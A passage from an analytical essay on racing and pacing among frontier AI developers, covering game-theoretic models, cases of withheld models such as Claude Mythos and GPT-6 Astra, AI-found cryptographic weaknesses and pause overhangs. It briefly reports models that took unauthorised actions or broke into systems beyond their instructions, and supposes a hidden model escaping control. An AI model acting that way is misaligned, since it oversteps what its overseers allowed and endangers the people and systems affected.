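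While a leader paces itself instead of racing, it gives up half a unit of capability a year, which lowers its profit growth by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If the hazard is above 0.15, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. The paper's cutoffs for a constant hazard are therefore (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) and (1 − *g*)*a*.

| Hazard per year | Is it an equilibrium for both firms always to race? | Is the pacing strategy an equilibrium? |
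|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Yes | No |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.15 | No | Yes |

Below the lower cutoff, either firm would break away from joint pacing. A firm that races alone earns at least as much as it would in a joint race, and it faces the same danger, because the danger depends on the more capable firm.

Between the cutoffs, slowing down is more profitable than racing only if the rival slows down too. With a discount rate of 25% and a hazard of 0.12, joint pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit and joint racing 5.9. Both firms prefer joint pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race. The model doesn't determine which outcome will occur, so public commitments might affect it by changing what each firm expects.

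### A leader that lets its rival catch up

The pacing strategy requires the leader to give up its lead. A leader at the threshold advances only as fast as the threshold does, while the follower races until it catches up. The two firms then pace together.

A leader that waits has to give up its lead before joint pacing begins, and until then it does worse than it would by racing. At a hazard of 0.12 and a discount rate of 25%, the formulas imply that a leader at the threshold will wait only if its lead is less than about 1.6 years of full-speed work. With a longer lead, it races forever. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a longer lead made the leader more careful, because it could use the lead for safety without losing the race.

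Firms may also be too far past the threshold to stop racing. At the same hazard and discount rate, two level firms will pause only if the threshold can catch up with them within about seven months. If they are further ahead of it, they keep racing, even though both would have preferred pacing had they started at the threshold. Two firms that raced from the threshold would reach this limit after seven months.

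Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.10 and 0.15 to 0.04 and 0.06. But both firms may still race if the hazard is between 0.04 and 0.06.

Having firms share the danger and change speed at any time is more realistic than having them choose a safety level once. The threshold is less realistic, because both firms know exactly where it is, while nobody can measure such a threshold for AI. The firms also can't make it rise faster by doing more safety research. The model leaves out copying, which lets followers catch up without working as fast as the leader.

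Even in this model, self-interested firms hold back only when the danger is very high. At a hazard of 0.09 a year they race, despite the resulting 59% chance of disaster within ten years, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also cared about harm to others.

Fast growth makes the problem worse. In the example, a year of joint racing raises profits by 22% if no disaster occurs. If it nearly tripled profits instead (*a* − *b* = 1), pacing would require a hazard of at least 0.5, or a 39% chance of disaster per year. Anthropic's revenue recently grew twelvefold in a year. Revenue isn't profit, and growth this fast can't last, but it suggests that developers currently have far more to gain from racing than the firms in the example.

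### Hidden capabilities

Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that keep each new model internal for a fixed time before deploying it. Rivals see the model only when it is deployed, so a firm can promise to pace itself, race in secret, and build a lead before anyone notices. If the delay is one year and *g* is 0.5, the cheating firm gains half a year of full-speed work. Its rival can start racing once it finds out, but the cheating firm keeps its lead.

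So the threat of a race deters cheating less as the delay grows. The next table shows the longest delay that still allows joint pacing in the example, again with a discount rate of 25%.

| Hazard per year | Longest delay that allows joint pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.105 | 8 months |
| 0.11 | 17 months |
| 0.12 | 39 months |
| 0.15 or more | Any delay |

Developers have so far kept models internal for weeks or months, so secrecy would prevent pacing in this example only if the hazard were barely above 0.10. The limits are much shorter if profits depend more strongly on capability. Multiplying *a*, *b*, the hazard and the discount rate by five divides every delay by five. The eight-month limit becomes about seven weeks, only slightly longer than the six weeks that Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview before its announcement.

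The paper suggests that firms could shorten the delay by admitting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models and could report on firms' internal progress. In *Racing to the Precipice*, information made teams less safe, but those teams chose only once and could use it only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to punish a rival that breaks away, which discourages rivals from doing so. Information about AI developers could have both effects, so evaluators might do more good by reporting whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace than by publishing exactly how far ahead it was.

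The model probably understates the harm from secrecy, because it assumes that hidden AI models are harmless until their developer deploys them. A hidden AI model could escape or cause damage while only its developer's staff were using it.

### How much of the speed comes from competition?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify a race between three AI developers. The race runs from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. Faster research ends the race sooner but leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three.

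Half of the industry's value goes to whichever developer wins a commercial prize. Each month of head start raises a developer's odds against a rival by about 8%. If three developers are level, each has a 33% chance of winning. A three-month lead over both rivals raises a developer's chance to 38%, and a one-year lead raises it to 55%.

The developers race because finishing a month sooner is worth 2.75% to each of them. Receiving the reward earlier is worth 0.25%, and the better chance of winning the prize is worth 2.5%. But each developer's own research causes only a third of the industry's hazard, so it will accept a month's delay only if the same delay by all three would reduce the total hazard over the whole period by at least 3 × 2.75 ≈ 8.3 percentage points. Under a rule that set one pace for everyone, a reduction of only 0.25 points would justify the delay, because no developer could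 gain on another by speeding up.

The following table shows Gan's main results. In the second row, the developers still choose separately, but arriving early no longer affects who wins the prize.

| Case | Share of compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
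| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These are calculations for a scenario, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on research, then chose the value of a head start that would make them do so. The prize therefore accounts for whatever part of that spending the other motives don't explain. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 4%. Competition for the prize then explains less than half of the difference on average, compared with about two thirds in the main case.

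The direction of the results is more convincing than their size. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In Gan's model, an agreement like this leaves the incentive to race unchanged. Even if every developer in the model raises the share of compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%, partly because the developers respond by racing faster.

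If developers published every advance immediately, they would slow down as much as they would under the common rule, because nobody could get ahead and each developer's research would affect the risk from all of them. Real open-weight releases fall well short of this. They usually come after a delay, some research stays private, and foreign rivals can use what is published.

Restraint by a single developer lowers the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research share to the 0.06% that the rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of the one the rule would bring. But each developer in this model chooses one research share for the whole period, so its rivals can't reward it for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond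 to each other's choices, so they can sometimes hold each other back without a binding rule.

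## When do developers hold a capable model back?

In 2026, developers held back models that were unusually good at breaking into computer systems or that took unauthorised actions. The best-documented holds lasted from a few days to nearly four months. A developer that expects a rival to match its model soon has less reason to wait, because the rival's release will expose the public to similar dangers anyway. A developer with a long lead loses less by waiting, and the wait does more good, but the developer also has more time to use the model alone.

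### What a leader gains and loses by general release

General release brings revenue and users, whose conversations can provide data for later models. It also shows investors that the company is ahead. But the developer gives up secrecy, rivals can distill the model, criminals can misuse it, and serving customers takes chips that the developer could have used for research.

The earlier payback example shows how much the expected lead matters. The model earns $1 billion a month in gross profit until a rival matches it, and $250 million a month afterwards. Suppose the developer replaces the model 12 months after finishing it, whether or not it releases the model immediately. If a rival matches the model two months after it is finished, the developer earns $4.5 billion by releasing it immediately and $2.5 billion by holding it back for two months. If the rival takes 12 months, those figures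 are $12 billion and $10 billion.

| Effect of general release | Match expected in 2 months | Match expected in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | A two-month hold costs $2bn, or 44% of the profit | A two-month hold costs $2bn, or 17% of the profit |
| Users and their data | A late release competes with an equal product from the start | Customers have no equal alternative for most of the year |
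| Standing with investors | The developer must show its lead quickly or not at all | It can show its lead later |
| Secrecy | Lasts two months at most | Could last a year |
| Distillation | Shortens the lead by two weeks, costing about $0.4bn | Shortens the lead by three months, costing about $2.3bn |
| Misuse | Begins up to two months earlier than it otherwise would | Begins up to 12 months earlier |
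| Chips taken from research | Cost up to 20 days of extra progress before the match | Cost up to four months of extra progress |

The distillation figures assume that access to the model's answers lets the rival finish in three quarters of the time. The research figures assume that the chips would have made the leader's progress a third faster. Both assumptions are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A developer with a short lead loses much of its profit by waiting and protects little.

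The misuse row also depends on the assumption that the rival releases its model when it catches up. If the rival holds its model back too, the public stays protected for longer. When chips are scarce, the developer loses less revenue by waiting, because it can use the same chips to run its older models. If those models could earn $800 million a month, holding the new one back costs only $200 million a month.

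### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its employees access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. The company offered it to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, instead of releasing it to the public, as Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reported. The programme, Project Glasswing, let the partners look for weaknesses in their own software before attackers could.

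Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser if told to. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, compared the decision to hold it back with OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI hadn't known what GPT-2 might do, and the model turned out to be harmless. The danger from Mythos was much more specific. Zvi believed Anthropic because it had demonstrated many of the bugs and won the cooperation of the largest technology and security companies, so a bluff would soon have failed.

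That is good evidence that the capability was real, but Anthropic may have had other motives. iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg article, notes that Mythos was large and expensive to run, and Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its existing products. Restricting access also made distillation harder. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, expected developers to keep more of their best models private for a mix of such reasons, including competitive advantage.

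According to the sceptical software blog Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, despite the restrictions. Within weeks, the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could finish the same simulated network attack as Mythos.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that blocked high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, The Next Web reports. Employees had first received access to Mythos Preview 105 days earlier. Anthropic did not make Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, publicly available. Fable 5 also refused or downgraded some requests for reasons that had more to do with the lead in AI training. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips.

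The week before, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. The government then restricted Fable, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The Next Web dates the shutdown to 12 June. According to the newsletter, if users can easily get around the safeguards on a dangerous model, the public in effect has the version that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

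### Did Anthropic give up much of its lead?

Amodei says Anthropic waited until June to make Mythos-class models generally available. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote on X on 21 October, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*. The delay was one of nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially and made AI safer. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's answer to the backlash over its leaked AI safety bill.

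Amodei was defending his company's reputation five days before it published its prospectus, and outsiders can't check how far ahead it was in February. Some evidence does support a lead of several months. Fable 5 topped every major benchmark when it came out, according to The Next Web, so apparently nobody had released a better model in the intervening 15 weeks. But Anthropic may have improved the model during that time, and GPT-5.5 had caught up on at least one important test much sooner.

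The word "sacrificed" needs more qualification. Anthropic's staff could use the model throughout, so the company gave up part of its market lead without necessarily giving up any of its technical lead. Its revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter, although access to Mythos was restricted for most of that period. Chips were already in short supply, so an earlier general release would have taken some from models that were selling well.

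While Anthropic was holding Mythos back, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, starting in early April, Gizmodo reports. Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Some of the engineers' new work would have been necessary whether or not Anthropic released Mythos, since a company with a valuable model has to protect it from thieves.

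How much time the delay gave defenders depends on whom they were worried about. Another American company, OpenAI, had a similar tool within weeks, but it could monitor its customers and block suspicious ones, which nobody can do with an open-weight model. In October, six months after the announcement of Mythos, Anthropic said that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses. Glasswing's partners therefore had about half a year to find and repair bugs before anyone could download a comparable model.

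### OpenAI's three Astra decisions

In August 2026, OpenAI found that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks, and introduced new safety practices. Anthropic had just said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies seemed to have swapped roles. Both were preparing to go public, so releasing a model later than the other could be expensive.

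OpenAI held GPT-6 Astra back briefly. It began offering the model to a limited group of organisations on 3 September and said in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic had limited Mythos to its partners for nine weeks before releasing a restricted version.

OpenAI stopped the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to weigh the model's greater capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI did sell a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol.

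Holding back a model because criminals could misuse it achieves less once they can get something similar elsewhere. But if the model is dangerous because it exceeds its instructions, a rival's equally capable model doesn't make it safer. The developer may also have a commercial reason to wait in this case, since few customers want an agent that breaks into systems they didn't ask it to access.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and added tighter safeguards, which OpenAI says also block some legitimate security testing. In the meantime, according to TecAdmin, Google had released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Google had previewed Carbon to cyber defenders in late October, so it also gave them a head start, though only of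 a few weeks.

OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra, at the same rate as Fable 5.2. Zvi thought it was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. One user's preference is weak evidence, but it suggests that a developer can lose ground to competitors by holding a model back, even if it later releases a stronger one.

### Anthropic's hold in November

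On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It had also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes both passages. (The six weeks in the headline refer to a separate delay in training.)

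Limiting internal use is less common than withholding a model from the public. A developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it for research, so it loses revenue but may gain on its rivals. If it also restricts its own staff, it gives up some of that gain. Restricting staff makes sense if the developer fears what the model itself might do, because the model may cause harm even if only staff can use it.

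Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify such pauses and that the products Anthropic most needed to sell arrived on time. Fable 5.2 came out ten days before the company's shares began trading, and the release pause became public 11 days after. The shares rose about 7% that morning, although index funds also had to buy them that day. The blog admits that the timing doesn't prove Anthropic planned it. But a company that already sells the leading model risks little by delaying the next one for a few weeks, and Fable 5.2 still led Raschka's index in early December.

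The hold will hurt Anthropic more if it continues and a rival moves clearly ahead. By then Anthropic will also have to answer to shareholders. Its market value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and had fallen to about $1.3 trillion by the time of the announcement, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Anthropic's rules allow it to hold a model back for less time when its lead is short. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs when it develops and releases frontier models. It no longer promises to withhold a potentially unsafe model if another company has released one first, as Zvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, quotes a commitment to hold dangerous AI back "until and unless we no longer believe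 we have a significant lead".

There is a reasonable argument for this condition, since withholding a model does little to protect the public when an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But if every developer adopted it, the least careful company near the frontier could free all the others from their promises by selling a dangerous model. In the spring, Anthropic went further than the condition seems to require by holding Mythos back for weeks after GPT-5.5 had matched it on the network attack.

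### Repairing encryption before others can break it

The US government has tried to use the companies' lead to protect encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies did not name the systems and saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

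According to The Paypers, the agencies expect criminals and foreign adversaries to obtain similar AI capabilities eventually, and want companies to strengthen their systems before then. The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. Eight companies, including Google and OpenAI, supported a faster transition in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

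Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that much of the public discussion confused these undisclosed discoveries with research Anthropic had published two days earlier. Anthropic had used unreleased Claude models to study lattice problems, the mathematics behind several post-quantum methods. One of the four papers describes a quantum algorithm that would, in theory, solve some of these problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. For keys of the sizes in use, it would be far slower than existing methods.

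Anthropic tried and failed to turn the algorithm into a practical attack, according to its statement in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). Even so, the algorithm lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which underlie two of the new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic still considers both standards among the strongest methods available. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

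Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but also advised businesses to move quickly. Stronger claims rest on rumour. A partly satirical essay in The Algorithmic Bridge reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson claims to know of major but harmless cryptographic breakthroughs inside the laboratories, and that he takes rumours of dangerous ones seriously.

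A head start is harder to use here than it was with Mythos. A company can often fix a software bug with a single update, but an organisation that changes its encryption may have to replace hardware and coordinate with everyone it exchanges data with. The NSA advised operators to isolate and monitor any systems they can't repair immediately. If Chinese developers are nine months behind America's internal models, as ChinaTalk estimates, they could have similar abilities by about September 2027. But that estimate is an average based on test scores, and a particular mathematical discovery could come much earlier or much later.

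Delay also can't protect data that somebody has already copied. Intelligence agencies collect encrypted messages to read later if they can, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". And a discovery may be easier to steal than a model. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility that hackers will steal code-breaking methods from the companies that found them. A thief could use a stolen method without a giant training run.

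Soghoian criticises the secrecy itself. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets the civilian standards, published one short statement without technical details. As he understands it, the outside experts who know more have promised to keep quiet. Security teams therefore can't tell which systems to repair first. But naming the affected systems would help attackers decide where to search, and even from the joint statement they could learn that there was something to find. Withholding the details is defensible for a few months of repairs, but it becomes harder to justify if most organisations need those details to begin the repairs.

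### Time for defenders, or a hidden frontier?

Supporters of withholding can point to Mythos and the cryptography disclosures as cases where defenders learned of a danger before most attackers could exploit it. Zvi argues that a large American lead makes this possible. He thinks some of the consequences might be terrifying if new capabilities appeared at the same time in models that anyone could download.

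Critics worry about who gets the protection and power of the best models, and Big Technology asks who benefits when a handful of companies that already dominate the industry get those models first. There is a good security reason to give these companies early access, because they maintain much of the software that needs repair. That reason is much weaker if they can also use the model for ordinary product development while smaller competitors wait.

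Outsiders already find it hard to judge the gap between internal and released models. Anthropic's August risk report described an internal system, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that the company did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The unreleased models behind the lattice papers are another sign of this gap.

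A constant delay before release holds back more capability when progress speeds up. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the 105 days between the first internal use of Mythos and the release of Fable 5 correspond to about four points. Tech Trenches reports that the evaluator METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found capability on well-specified tasks improving about twice as fast as before. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. If general capability also improved twice as fast, the same delay would correspond to about eight points. However, METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

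The Algorithmic Bridge predicts that the public will lose access to frontier models, because a single user who gets around a model's safeguards could cause a catastrophe. The public still had access in November, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all put new flagship models on sale within ten days. Anthropic sold Fable 5.2 to everyone, and sold Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to organisations that passed its checks. Developers can therefore withhold a dangerous ability and still release the model, as long as the safeguards work.

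Outside evaluators could reduce the secrecy without making a model public. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access". Zvi considers this an excellent commitment in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully honoured it, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. The evaluators' reports matter to rivals as well as the public, because hidden progress undermines mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

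## What happens to a lead when the leader pauses?

If the leader pauses alone, another large American developer might catch up in a few weeks, while a follower that has few chips and relies on copying might take up to a year. If everyone pauses, the gap stays the same but chips keep accumulating, so anyone who restarts in secret can close it faster than before. The training pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 lasted from 11 days to at least six weeks, too short to stand out in public test scores.

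### Does a pause build an overhang?

Opponents of a pause argue that it creates a training overhang. Factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods, so when the pause ends, developers can train a much larger and more efficient model than the last one. If only some developers stop, the others take the lead.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that takeoff would probably be slower if powerful AI came soon, because there would be less of a compute overhang. The AI researcher Nora Belrose applied the overhang argument to pauses in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She expected research to move to countries with laxer rules during a pause, and capabilities to jump when it ended.

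The earlier formula for capability, *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, can be used to estimate roughly how large the jump would be. Suppose all large training runs stop for a year, during which the compute available for the largest run grows fivefold and better methods cut the compute needed sixfold. The first run after the pause then has 30 times as much effective compute as the last one before it, which adds 0.168 × ln 30 ≈ 0.57 points. The frontier normally gains about 0.55 points a year, so about a year's progress would arrive in one step. The largest steps between leading models since GPT-4 were worth about five months of progress.

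This calculation assumes that researchers find better methods just as fast without large runs to test them on, which is doubtful. It also assumes that nobody limits the supply of chips. If the supply stopped growing too, the jump would shrink to 0.168 × ln 6 ≈ 0.30 points, or about six and a half months of progress. A government that can stop training runs must already know where the chips are, so it could probably limit chip purchases as well. A company that pauses alone can't limit its rivals' purchases.

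In 2023, AI Impacts looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found no clear example. That is some evidence against the overhang argument, but few technologies depend as heavily as AI does on one input that keeps getting cheaper even when they aren't using it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superhuman AI, reply to Altman in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that racing can use up only the training overhang, and that an inference overhang would remain however quickly developers finished training. They add that an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might soon discover algorithms and chip designs that let thousands of faster AIs run.

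Their other objection is that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and that building stronger systems sooner doesn't solve this. Altman had argued that a slower takeoff would give people more time to solve safety problems through experience. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether safety researchers need better models to study or more years to work. The supplement also notes that Altman went on to build far more computing hardware. Even if his argument is right, this is a reason to doubt that it guided OpenAI's decisions.

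### How long can a halted leader stay ahead?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower over the same period of AI development as Gan's earlier paper on three developers. The follower's own research advances it by an amount *a* each month, and diffusion, meaning everything it learns from the leader, closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap.

If the gap is *G* when the leader halts, and *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after

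*T* = (1 ÷ *δ*) × ln(1 + *δG* ÷ *a*) months.

Suppose the gap is 100 units, the follower's research adds 3.4 units a month, and diffusion closes 13.2% of the gap each month. At first the follower gains 16.6 units a month, so at that pace it is six months behind. Once the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap shrinks, and its gains slow to 3.4 units a month by the time it catches up. The gap falls to 59 units after three months, 31 after six and 13 after nine, and closes only after 12.

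In Gan's full model, the follower's own research speeds up as it gets more chips and better AI, and diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month. The follower still catches up in 12 months, but only because Gan set the model up to give that result. He took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, which had estimated them by judgement. The model's new result is that, given these estimates, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion.

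That share means the follower does very little research itself, about as much as the leader could do with 1.7% of its own compute. In the next table, the lag is still six months, but the follower has more compute and less diffusion. The table also shows how quickly the follower could catch up if both countries paused and the follower later broke the pause.

| Follower's research compute, relative to the leader's | Initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start | After a 12-month mutual pause | After a 24-month mutual pause |
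|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| About 7% | 61% | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | 3.6 months |
| About 18% | 41% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 50% | None | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 100% | None | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

Chinese developers may have about a fifth as much compute as American ones, in line with the gap in cloud spending. If so, the row for 18% fits them better than Gan's main case, and an American leader that paused would keep its lead for less than eight months.

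A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months even if it copies nothing. It has to repeat the leader's last six months of work, but it has more chips than the leader had at the time. For a follower with equal compute that is *L* months behind, Gan's formula becomes

*T* = 12 × log₂(2 − 2^(−*L*/12)) months.

A rival two months behind would catch up in 1.8 months, and one seven weeks behind would catch up in a little over six weeks. Seven weeks is the median time a model has held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gaps between the leading American companies are much closer to seven weeks than to 12 months.

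A leader can also slow down without stopping. In Gan's model, it stays ahead if the compute it puts into research is at least equivalent to the follower's research. In the main case, this takes only 0.86% of the leader's compute, instead of the usual 50%. Against a rival with equal compute, it takes the full 50%, so the leader eventually falls behind after any lasting slowdown. Even when the leader stays ahead, slowing down shrinks the gap and leaves less time for a complete stop later.

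Reducing diffusion gives a paused leader more time. Halving it adds 2.9 months to the 12 in the main case, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5. A leader that used the pause to prevent theft and distillation could therefore regain some of the time it lost by pausing. But diffusion also includes papers, staff who change companies and what rivals learn from products on sale.

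### What if both sides stop?

If both countries stop, neither loses ground, but their chips keep accumulating. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After two years, each side has 16 times as many chips and could do research four times as fast. A follower that secretly restarted would then need 5.7 months to reach the frozen frontier instead of 12. (The time doesn't fall by three quarters because extra chips don't speed up diffusion in the model.)

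A pause also shortens the leader's remaining work. At full speed, the whole period takes 18 months. By Gan's formula, it would take 11.2 months after a 12-month pause and 6.5 months after a 24-month pause. A one-year pause would therefore postpone the end by only about five months, so the model supports the overhang argument on speed.

In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% after a 12-month mutual pause and 7% after a 24-month one. The risk falls because safety research continues while capabilities stand still. If the leader pauses alone for a year and does safety research, the chance is 29%. If it uses all its compute to serve customers during that year, the chance is 71%, so most of the benefit comes from the safety research.

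These percentages depend on the assumption that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

Gan also asked how long both countries would want to keep such an agreement. In his example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a race 1, and a successful secret advance 3.2. To deter cheating, inspectors must have at least a 32% chance of catching it in time, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5. As catch-up time shrinks, they have to catch it sooner, which costs more. At 18.9 months into the pause, the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and from then on adequate inspections would cost more than a country gains from cooperating.

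| Assumption changed | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| A secret advance by the leader also gets faster as chips accumulate | Month 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | Month 25.5 |
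| The whole period takes 36 months at full speed | Month 19.1 |
| Governments face the simulated risks, 80% for a race | Month 10.4, starting only in month 6.1 |

Gan says that his values for survival and control are not based on evidence, so the dates are illustrations. They show that the result depends heavily on the cost of inspections and the growth of compute, and hardly at all on the length of the period. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, which is longer than the agreement lasts in any row.

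The shrinking catch-up time is more robust than the dates, because it follows whenever chips accumulate while capability stays fixed. It also suggests freezing the number of chips as part of the agreement, a remedy that the main model leaves out because Gan treats the growth of compute as given. A follower that broke such an agreement after two years would have no more chips than on the first day, so catch-up time would stay at 12 months.

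### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading developers' rules make it easier for them to keep going when rivals do. Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 as a promise to match more capable models with stronger safeguards, and revised it several times. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level without fully defining the fourth, which it had once promised to do first. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the original rule.

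In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported at the time. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had already changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones, according to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026).

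Under a condition like Anthropic's, only the company best able to pause would have to do so. But pausing uses up its lead, and once the lead is no longer significant, the reason to pause disappears. If a rival with equal compute were two months behind, this would take less than eight weeks. Such a pause could give the company time to make a specific repair, but hardly to solve a research problem that takes years.

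Companies can also make a slowdown conditional on everyone else joining. Tech Trenches said an earlier Anthropic pledge of this kind "never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse. Zvi concluded from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own, but would limit the pace of frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a conditional promise can work if each firm can see what the others are doing and the danger is great enough, but it isn't clear that either condition holds.

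In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, reprinted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

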